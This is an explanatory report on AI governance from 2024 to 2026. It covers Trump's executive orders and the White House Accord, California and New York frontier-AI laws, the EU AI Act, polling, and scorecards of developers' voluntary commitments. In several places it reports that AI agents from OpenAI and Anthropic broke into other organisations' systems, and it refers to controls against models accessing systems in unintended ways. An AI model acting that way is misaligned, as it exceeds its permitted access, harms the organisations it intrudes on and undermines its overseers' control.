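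### The December 2025 order against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and he told the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered too burdensome. States with such laws risked losing some federal broadband money. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override many state rules, with exceptions for matters such as child safety.

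A company that sells one model nationwide may have to comply with 50 different sets of rules, which is harder for a start-up to afford than for Google. The strictest large state could also end up setting the rules for the whole country, although voters elsewhere have no say in its laws.

However, a president cannot repeal a state law. Only Congress or the courts can override it, and in July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI regulation. The order therefore mainly made it riskier for states to pass and enforce AI laws. Without it, states would have been freer to regulate AI, but developers would still have wanted a single national standard.

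In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, an approach it called "reverse federalism". Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that Sam Altman met congressional leaders that week, and that two House members, one from each party, had their own draft, the Great American AI Act.

### Who was in charge in 2026

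David Sacks, Trump's chief adviser on AI in 2025, wanted as little regulation as possible. By June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was leading the response to Mythos, so Amazon's warning about Fable 5 went to an official who was already worried about attacks on banks.

Officials responsible for preventing attacks, such as those at the NSA, generally wanted more control and longer reviews, while economic and technology advisers, including Sacks, wanted less. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said at a summit in New Delhi in February that he favoured regulating AI sector by sector, according to MeriTalk.

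The companies were divided too, with Meta and xAI opposed to long reviews and OpenAI and Anthropic in favour of some federal oversight.

Trump cancelled the signing of the executive order on 21 May, which delayed it by 12 days and gave its opponents time to weaken it. But the text he signed on 2 June was nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*).

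The change of official only partly explains the tougher policy. Sacks himself defended the export-control order the day after it took effect, and Mythos would have alarmed whoever was in charge. Another president would probably also have asked to test such models before release. Trump's choice of advisers had more influence on how long the government could take to test them and whether developers had to agree to the tests.

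### Trump's rejection of guardrails

In September 2026, after Dario Amodei called for slower development of new models, Trump repeatedly dismissed the danger. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang put him on speakerphone at a technology conference in Los Angeles, and Trump told the audience that "the whole thing is a hoax". IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reports that he also said "we have to be careful", but that being careful did not mean stopping an industry.

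On 14 September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He said the government already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies, according to Scripps News' *Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation*. Scribner (2026) noted in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* that it was the third time in three days he had argued against safety regulation.

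These statements changed no law, but an agency drafting compulsory rules now had reason to expect that Trump would reject them. Companies could expect him to accept voluntary promises, but they could not assume he would leave them alone, because he had also reminded them of his existing powers, which his officials had used against Anthropic three months earlier. Congress had not passed a general law before Trump spoke, so his statements probably did more to discourage new rules than to stop any that were about to take effect.

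### The case for voluntary rules

The administration's preference for voluntary rules rests on speed, rivalry with China, and the dangers of overregulation and regulatory capture.

Leading developers were releasing new frontier models about every seven weeks in early 2026. A rule that takes two years to write would describe models no longer in use, and a mistake in it could take years to correct. For example, governments took four years to fix controls on intrusion software that inadvertently covered cybersecurity defenders' work. By contrast, companies and officials can revise a voluntary standard at their next meeting.

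Trump's argument about China was "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If American developers slow down and Chinese developers don't, Chinese companies will still release dangerous models, which the US government cannot test or regulate. Many will have open weights, so no American order can withdraw them. A large American lead might make the world safer, because a developer that is far ahead has time to stop and fix a problem.

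Overregulation could also do a lot of harm. In the White House order of 2 June, Trump wrote that his government would "refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reported that investment in data centres and their equipment had accelerated growth and lifted share prices. Hacking and fraud are already crimes whether or not the criminal uses AI. The June export-control order also showed that officials could use existing law to get a model offline within hours, even if the order's legal basis was doubtful.

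Finally, the largest developers were among those asking for rules. Sacks had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in 2025, and a licensing system that OpenAI and Anthropic helped design might well suit them better than it would suit a new competitor.

These arguments are strongest against long reviews before release and weaker against a duty to report serious incidents, which would hardly slow a developer down. The need for speed is a reason to let an agency update its rules quickly, but not to let companies ignore them. Altman, who had as much to lose from Chinese competition as anyone, wrote in September that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

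Voluntary rules can also favour large companies. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) described the White House's August meeting with the major developers about a testing framework that smaller developers could not read.

### What the White House Accord contains

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives its formal title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It is one page long, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company agreed to four "layers of controls and audits":

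1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use. These cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
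4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices. According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

The Accord's design resembles the rules for financial reporting. Since 2002, large companies listed in the United States have had to assess their internal controls, have an outside auditor examine them and maintain an independent audit committee. But those requirements are law, and a public body inspects the auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nothing in its text would let him fine a company that broke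 it.

*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Zuckerberg thought the promise of controls and audits from every major American laboratory should give people more confidence in the technology. Amodei was more cautious on the day he signed, telling reporters that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion".

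Outside experts disagreed about the Accord. AP quotes Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, who thought it balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that anyone should put "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, wanted legal liability and regulation because the public suffers the consequences when developers race each other.

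### Whether the Accord changed anything

The companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. All of the signatories except xAI had signed Biden's commitments, which included external testing. The Accord added a role for the board and a promise to prevent unintended hacking. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed Biden's commitments, did not sign the Accord.

OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have strengthened their controls without Trump. Both had disclosed over the summer that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and both chief executives were calling for more safeguards. Meta is the most likely exception, since Zuckerberg had lobbied in May against even a voluntary government review. Trump could get Zuckerberg to sign the same text as Meta's rivals, who could not easily have persuaded him themselves.

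The September AI Responsibility Accord did not end the voluntary government testing scheme Trump ordered in June, and a developer can follow both. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the Accord as a move in the opposite direction from June, but the change was smaller than that suggests. Trump was responding in June to what attackers might do with a model, and in September mainly to what models had done by themselves.

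### From "Artificial Intelligence" to "Super Intelligence"

Trump also changed the government's name for the technology. On 22 September he told the United Nations General Assembly that the word "artificial" made it "sound fake". A week later he ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, reports, websites and other non-statutory documents. According to the order's text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the new term better captures the "rapidly advancing capabilities" of these systems. In the newspaper's view, the aim was to improve the technology's worsening public image.

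Trump's order defined "super intelligence" to cover exactly the technologies that the law already calls artificial intelligence, so no company gained or lost a legal duty. He also gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a definition for Congress and say whether it should replace the existing one, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. That proposal could matter more, because a narrower definition could exempt products that existing laws now cover.

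The new name can also mislead. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that greatly surpasses people at almost everything. Official documents now also use the word for a simple program that sorts applications.

Agencies adopted the name quickly. At the Pentagon, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office and redesigned its website. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that experts wanted the renamed office to publish as much information as the old one had. The government's policy on frontier models would probably have been the same without the order.

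### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* lists three other leaders:

- Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection and competition agency;
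- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer;
- Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

According to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, the Force's members also include Vance and Bessent. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

Its main task is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". It also deals with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies on the government's behalf. Its report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due on 1 February 2027, 120 days after the announcement.

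Clayton's appointment may affect the policy because he has access to intelligence about foreign attackers, which matters when officials judge who might misuse a model. He also knows how audits and board committees work and fail, because he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, in Trump's first term. However, intelligence agencies keep most of their evidence secret, which will make the Force's conclusions harder for outsiders to check.

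The Force could help with a problem OpenAI had in June, when it did not know how many agencies had to agree to its release of GPT-5.6 Sol. But the government still did not have a single AI office. On 5 November the Justice Department created its own Super Intelligence Task Force to protect American technology from foreign states, organised criminals and fraudsters. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes Attorney General Todd Blanche as saying the unit would help his department work with Clayton. Without the Force, agencies would have gone on setting policy in their own areas, with less coordination from the White House.

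### The November outages

From Thursday 12 November to Tuesday 17 November, a different major US computer system failed each weekday. Airlines had to stop flying nationwide, the longest such halt since the 11 September 2001 attacks. Microsoft's email, Apple's payment service, JPMorgan Chase and an internal NSA network also had problems.

Clayton told Congress on 18 November that these were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes" and not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack. WOKV's *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* reports that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat with access to intelligence as vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, also saw no sign of an attack. His agreement makes Clayton's assurance more credible, since he had no political reason to protect Trump.

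AI may still have played an indirect part. Models were finding old flaws so quickly that organisations had to repair many systems at once, which Warner thought put them under great strain. But Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) found only one failure that officials had publicly tied to AI. The NSA's network went down while staff were repairing a flaw that researchers had discovered with heavy help from AI. Microsoft said its outage was unrelated to AI, and officials blamed the halt to flights on the installation of a router in Arkansas.

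Evidence of AI-assisted attacks was also growing. The FBI warned that hackers were using ARTEX, a Chinese-designed tool that uses language models to test systems for weaknesses. John Hultquist of Google's threat intelligence group said most attackers were still exploiting known flaws, but much faster and on a larger scale (quoted in Phillips (2026), *National intelligence director*).

### Whether November changed the policy

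Trump called the outages "fine" (The Korea Times, *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated*, 2026), and after flights were halted he told reporters that he did not take any responsibility. Other officials took the problem more seriously. Vance cancelled a conference appearance to attend meetings about it (Tangermann, *The Trump Administration Is Absolutely Flailing*, 2026). Clayton called for "an upgrade across our digital infrastructure" and on 22 November warned the public to expect more disruptions.

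The Force had already met on 12 November, the day the failures began, to discuss how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. Michael described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. The members also looked for ways to let companies disclose attacks without fear of being sued. They did not announce any mandatory reporting. In September, Congress had extended legal protection for companies that share such information, but only until early December.

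Although the administration called for upgrades, it had proposed in the spring to cut $700 million from the programmes of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps others defend their systems. The agency had lost more than 1,000 employees since Trump returned to office. At a hearing on 18 November, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin did not directly answer whether those cuts had been a mistake.

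On 2 December, after AI companies disclosed discoveries about cryptography, the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to new encryption. It did not impose new duties on the developers whose models had made the discoveries.

### The deadlines agreed on 3 December

The next day the Force met the Accord's signatories, with SpaceX representing xAI, which had become part of it. According to the White House statement reported by CNA, they set these dates:

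| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how it will introduce controls that stop models from accessing systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for its internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance |

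The first date gave companies four weeks to hire an auditor. An auditor that started on 31 December would have one month before the board committee met and the Force's report was due, so the first reviews will probably describe plans more than results.

These deadlines were the clearest tightening of policy after the outages, but there is little evidence that the outages caused it. The deadlines applied to promises the companies had made in September, and the agreement needed dates to have any effect. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic are a better explanation than a faulty router for the concern about models entering other systems. Democrats were also due to take control of Congress in January, which gave both Trump and the companies a reason to show that self-policing worked.

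A company that misses a deadline doesn't break any law, but Trump could still criticise it publicly, keep it out of government contracts or let the Commerce Department look for a reason to restrict its next model.

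## Governors, European leaders and public opinion

Governors and European leaders usually influence laws by responding to a text that a legislature has written. A US governor can sign a bill, veto it, or threaten a veto to get it changed. A national leader in the European Union cannot veto most EU laws and so needs allies among the other member states.

### Newsom's veto of SB 1047

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the largest models to send safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to shut down any model they controlled. The attorney general could have held developers liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The Decoder adds that outside auditors would have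 checked the developers' safety protocols.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered models based on their cost and the amount of computing used to train them. He wrote that a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, regardless of where people used it. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe and accepted that the state might have to act alone if Congress did not.

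He had signed 17 other AI laws in the previous 30 days, on subjects such as deepfakes and watermarks, according to the California governor's office (2024). He also asked a group of academics to recommend rules for frontier models.

Newsom objected that SB 1047 measured models by size, but a year after vetoing it he signed a law with the same kind of threshold, so that objection cannot fully explain the veto. He could reply that a crude threshold matters less when a law imposes light duties. If so, the real obstacle was how heavy SB 1047's duties were, which the industry also objected to. The San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organisations that registered opposition to the bill.

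AI developers disagreed about the bill. After lawmakers replaced possible criminal penalties with civil ones and narrowed the attorney general's powers, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", according to a news report carried by techyes. OpenAI opposed the bill. Newsom therefore could not have made his decision by trusting developers in general, because there were expert companies on both sides.

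### What Wiener gave up to get SB 53

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, and not punish certain employees who reveal serious dangers. The law applies to developers that train models with more than a set amount of computation. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must disclose more, according to Bloomberg Government's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Report Rules* (2025).

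The bill lost much of its force in its last weeks in the legislature:

- Lawmakers removed the requirement for outside audits, which Newsom's own expert group had recommended.
- They cut the maximum fine for a disaster from $10 million to $1 million.
- Developers no longer had to report the theft of a model's weights unless someone was injured or killed.
- Developers could black out trade secrets in their published plans, and the state got no power to see what was underneath.

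The expert group had summed up its approach as "trust but verify". Without audits or access to the redacted passages, California officials had to rely more on trust in the developers.

Companies took part in these changes, but it is hard to tell which company obtained which change. Wiener's office told the San Francisco Public Press that the talks involved the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener talked to TechNet, an industry group. When the newspaper asked who had made particular edits, the office said it was "unable to answer these questions". Gizmodo, citing Politico, reported that lawmakers made one disclosure duty less detailed partly at the industry's request.

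OpenAI had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with Democratic connections over the previous year, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. In a letter, OpenAI asked Newsom to consider companies compliant with state rules if they followed federal or international frameworks. The letter may have backfired, as Transformer's *We’re all behind The Curve* cites a Politico report that some legislators received it badly.

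Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reported on the day of the signing that Meta called it "a positive step". By then, Meta no longer risked anything by supporting it. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet stayed opposed. The leading developers had less to lose than in 2024, because the law mostly required what they had already promised to do. Sen. Scott Wiener's office described the bill as turning their voluntary commitments into law. Newsom later said it "does a little, not enough".

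### California's audit laws of 2026

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws on the audits that SB 53 had left out. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law to register with the state. A registered auditor may not check its own earlier work or have a financial interest that could bias it. It also may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for the same matter at the audited company within the past year. SB 813 creates a higher, optional credential for "independent verification organizations" that can show they know how to assess AI risks.

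Neither of California's new AI laws requires developers to hire an auditor, so the title of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains the incentive they offer instead. If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, an audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer may therefore pay for an audit if it expects lawsuits, but it can skip the audit if it expects a bad result. Illinois went further in July by requiring annual audits of major frontier developers.

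| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | SB 813 and AB 1405 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsom's decision | Veto | Signature | Signature |
| Main content | Safety plans, liability and the ability to shut a model down | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Rules for auditors |
| Must developers have an outside audit? | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Wanted federal or international compliance to count instead | In favour |
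| Industry groups | Opposed | Mostly opposed | Business Software Alliance opposed |

OpenAI announced its support for California's AI auditing legislation on the day Newsom signed it and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Supporting an optional audit commits OpenAI to little, so the announcement is weak evidence that the company had changed its mind about state regulation. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, argued that California was creating its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing.

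Falling trust in developers probably helped the two laws pass after the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) quotes a statement in which Newsom referred to "recent incidents". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the public could not expect the industry to "grade its own homework". But *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, traces SB 813 to the expert group, which reported in June 2025, before the incidents.

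Nine days after signing, Newsom issued an executive order that moved some of the deadlines forward by about a year, into 2027. He also asked for expert advice by 16 November 2026 on placing auditors inside frontier developers and on a "kill switch" that the government could verify. He had vetoed a weaker version of the kill switch two years earlier in SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models.

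### How Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. The bill would have required developers to publish and follow safety plans and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It would also have barred them from releasing a model they found to create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which MultiState describes as 100 serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. Even this ban relied heavily on trust, because developers would have judged the risk themselves.

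A New York governor can negotiate changes to a bill after the legislature has passed it. In this procedure, called chapter amendments, the governor signs the original bill and legislative leaders promise to pass a second one with the agreed changes. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes how Governor Kathy Hochul used it for the RAISE Act. She reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless legislators replaced its whole text with California's law.

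New York Governor Kathy Hochul crossed out the entire AI bill and substituted wording almost identical to SB 53, Axios reported on 11 December (*N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025). Sources told City & State (2025) that legislators had received this as a take-it-or-leave-it offer and that their leaders would not accept a straight copy of SB 53. Both sides made concessions, and Hochul signed the bill on 19 December, the last day she had to decide.

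| | As the legislature passed it | After the bargain with Hochul |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours (California allows 15 days) |
| Safety plan | Published before a model's release | Published, but not necessarily before release |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
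| Enforcement | Attorney general | Adds a new state office, which developers pay for |

The figures for fines come from IAPP. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes the new office, which can write rules and must publish an annual report on AI safety. The office was the main provision legislators won that goes beyond California's law.

The fines are too small to affect a large developer's decisions much. In the earlier example, a company expected to lose $30 million by reporting a weakness and $20 million by hiding it, with a 10% chance of exposure. A $1 million fine adds only $100,000 to the expected cost of hiding. The original $10 million fine would have added $1 million, still not enough to make the company report. An office that finds more hidden incidents would affect the decision more, because it raises the chance of exposure.

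Lobbying is better documented in New York than in California. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reported that groups such as NetChoice were pressing Hochul in November to reject the bill. Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and others, campaigned against it for three months. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that industry lobbyists, who argued that companies needed uniform state laws, negotiated changes that brought the bill closer to SB 53. Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the Assembly, blamed the changes on pressure from Big Tech, though Fox News noted that he was running for Congress and was a target of the campaign.

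However, Hochul did not simply follow the industry's requests. *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, published by Transformer, cites unnamed sources who said that New York's own technology lobby, Tech:NYC, preferred some of the original wording to California's. Her rewrite went further than the group had asked. In her approval message, quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". A governor could want the same rules as California for that reason alone. Lobbying probably made her bargain harder, but the public evidence does not show what she would have signed without it.

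In May 2026, Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement for the state's 2024 AI Act while xAI and the US Justice Department were suing over the original. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

### Three governments against the draft EU AI Act

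By November 2023 the European Parliament and the member states had almost finished negotiating the EU's AI Act, but they still disagreed about foundation models, the large general models on which other companies build products. France, Germany and Italy then circulated a joint paper, which Reuters obtained. They wanted the Act to regulate particular uses of AI and to leave foundation models to "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Developers would have had to publish information about their models but would not at first have faced penalties for breaking a code.

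France, Germany and Italy needed only one more country to block a law under the EU's voting rules. A law needs the support of 55% of member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. A minority can block it if it includes at least four states with more than 35% of the population, and the three countries had about 47% between them.

France, Germany and Italy feared that binding rules would handicap Europe's own developers. France had Mistral AI and Germany had Aleph Alpha, and both companies argued against strict duties on models. Mistral had unusually good access to the French government because its advisers included Cédric O, a former digital minister. Lobbying may explain the governments' position, although Italy took the same position without a developer of similar prominence. The French argument looked weaker in February 2024, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft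 that included an investment, because lighter rules for a European rival to the American companies would then also have helped one of them.

The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 that kept binding duties. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, follow a copyright policy and summarise its training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test those models and protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The three governments won some concessions. Developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply, and open models are exempt from some of the lighter duties. President Emmanuel Macron still complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced.

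### Delay and enforcement in the European Union

In 2026 the EU postponed a different part of the Act, the duties on "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. These duties were due to apply from August 2026 but will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

More than 40 European companies, including Mistral and Airbus, had asked for a two-year pause in July 2025. The European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, refused at the time but proposed a delay four months later. The companies' request may have contributed to that decision, but the technical standards that companies would use to comply were also late, which would have been a problem even without lobbying.

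The delay did not cover the duties on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, running its own tests on a model and, if necessary, restricting the model or having it withdrawn from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, compared with $1 million in California. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

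These powers also reduce how much the Commission has to trust a company. Meta refused to sign the code of practice in 2025, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it. Meta must still obey the Act, and officials can examine its models whether or not they believe the company.

### Whether the public trusts companies or governments

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024. It found that 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Among 1,013 AI experts who answered the same questions, 55% had little or no confidence in the companies and 53% had little or no confidence in the government.

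People who distrust the government may still want it to do more. For example, they may want strict rules but doubt that officials will write them. In the same survey, 58% of the public worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried that it would go too far.

In early 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted various governments to regulate AI. In the median country, 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. Among Americans, 44% trusted their own country to regulate AI and 47% did not. Trust was 54% among Republicans and 36% among Democrats. Trump had just returned to office, so many people's answers may have partly reflected their views of him. Low trust in "government" therefore does not necessarily mean that people object to regulators as such.

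In a survey by TechEquity, a group that campaigns for economic justice in the technology industry, 70% of Californians supported strong AI laws, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Most people would probably agree that laws should be strong, so the result does not show whether Californians would have preferred SB 1047 to SB 53.

In experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read randomly assigned headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Developers' warnings may therefore increase public concern without causing the distraction from other problems that critics fear. The experiments measured opinions soon after people read a headline, and those opinions may not last until an election.

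### The midterm elections of November 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. They took at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). They also gained six governorships, bringing their total to 30, their first majority since 2011.

Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. They think voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI policy. But the result combines two issues. A voter angry about a data centre near her home may have had no opinion on how the government should test frontier models. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that big majorities opposed building data centres in their own communities.

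Voters had other reasons to turn against the Republicans. In a separate analysis of its exit polls, CBS News (2026) called the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump". Young voters, Latinos and women all moved towards the Democrats, and majorities of each group said the cost of living was crucial to their vote. Most voters disapproved of Trump's tariffs and of his military action against Iran.

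A larger poll would not separate these reasons, because people who explain their own votes often name whatever has been in the news. Someone who has always voted for Democrats may say that AI mattered even though it didn't change her vote. The AP Voter Poll covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), and NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026) gives its margin of error as 0.6 percentage points. A sample that large is very good for measuring how people voted, but it doesn't correct for mistakes in how they explain their votes.

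### Why a poll does not show that opinion caused a policy

Even if AI was the deciding issue for many voters, that would not prove that public opinion caused a particular rule. Hochul signed the RAISE Act almost a year before the midterms, and Newsom signed the audit laws two months before. Both may have acted on what they expected voters to want, but a later exit poll cannot show whether they did.

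The order of events can also be misleading when a policy comes after a poll. The deadlines for the White House Accord's audits came a month after the election, but the companies had promised the audits before it. Leaders and companies also influence public opinion. A warning from Amodei, for example, could both alarm voters and persuade a governor, so their views would shift together even if the governor never looked at a poll.

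The election result could affect policy more directly than the opinions behind it. Democrats will lead the congressional committees from January 2027 and can summon AI company executives to testify. Senator Ed Markey joked on election night that Democrats would need "to plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". New Democratic attorneys general in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas can investigate companies under state law. However, many candidates had promised to act on data centres and digital surveillance, which they could do without regulating frontier models.

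A leader who changed position after learning what voters thought, while the bill and the lobbying stayed the same, would be better evidence that opinion mattered. Neither governor's record shows this. Newsom faced much the same voters in 2024 and 2025, but Wiener sent him a much weaker bill the second time. In New York, the bill's text changed substantially in the two weeks before Hochul signed it, far faster than public opinion usually changes.

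## Checking what developers say

An official deciding how far to believe a developer can start with its record. Developers have made many public safety promises since 2023, and researchers have tried to work out which they kept.

### Scores for kept promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined the eight commitments that 16 companies made to the Biden White House. It split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders try to break its models. A company scored 1 on an indicator if the researchers found enough evidence in what the company itself had published by the end of 2024, and 0 otherwise.

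OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13%. The average score was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, took the top six places. Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company with good security has a reason not to describe it. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so the promise about weights hardly applied to them. Scores can also be too high, because companies earn points with their own accounts of what they do. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show that a company has kept them, and that companies report on each promise, for example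 after six months.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades AI companies twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades. The table shows the results for the five American developers. "Existential safety" means preparation for extreme risks from future systems that match or exceed human abilities.

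| Company | Overall | Previous edition | Safety framework | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D | C- | F | D+ |
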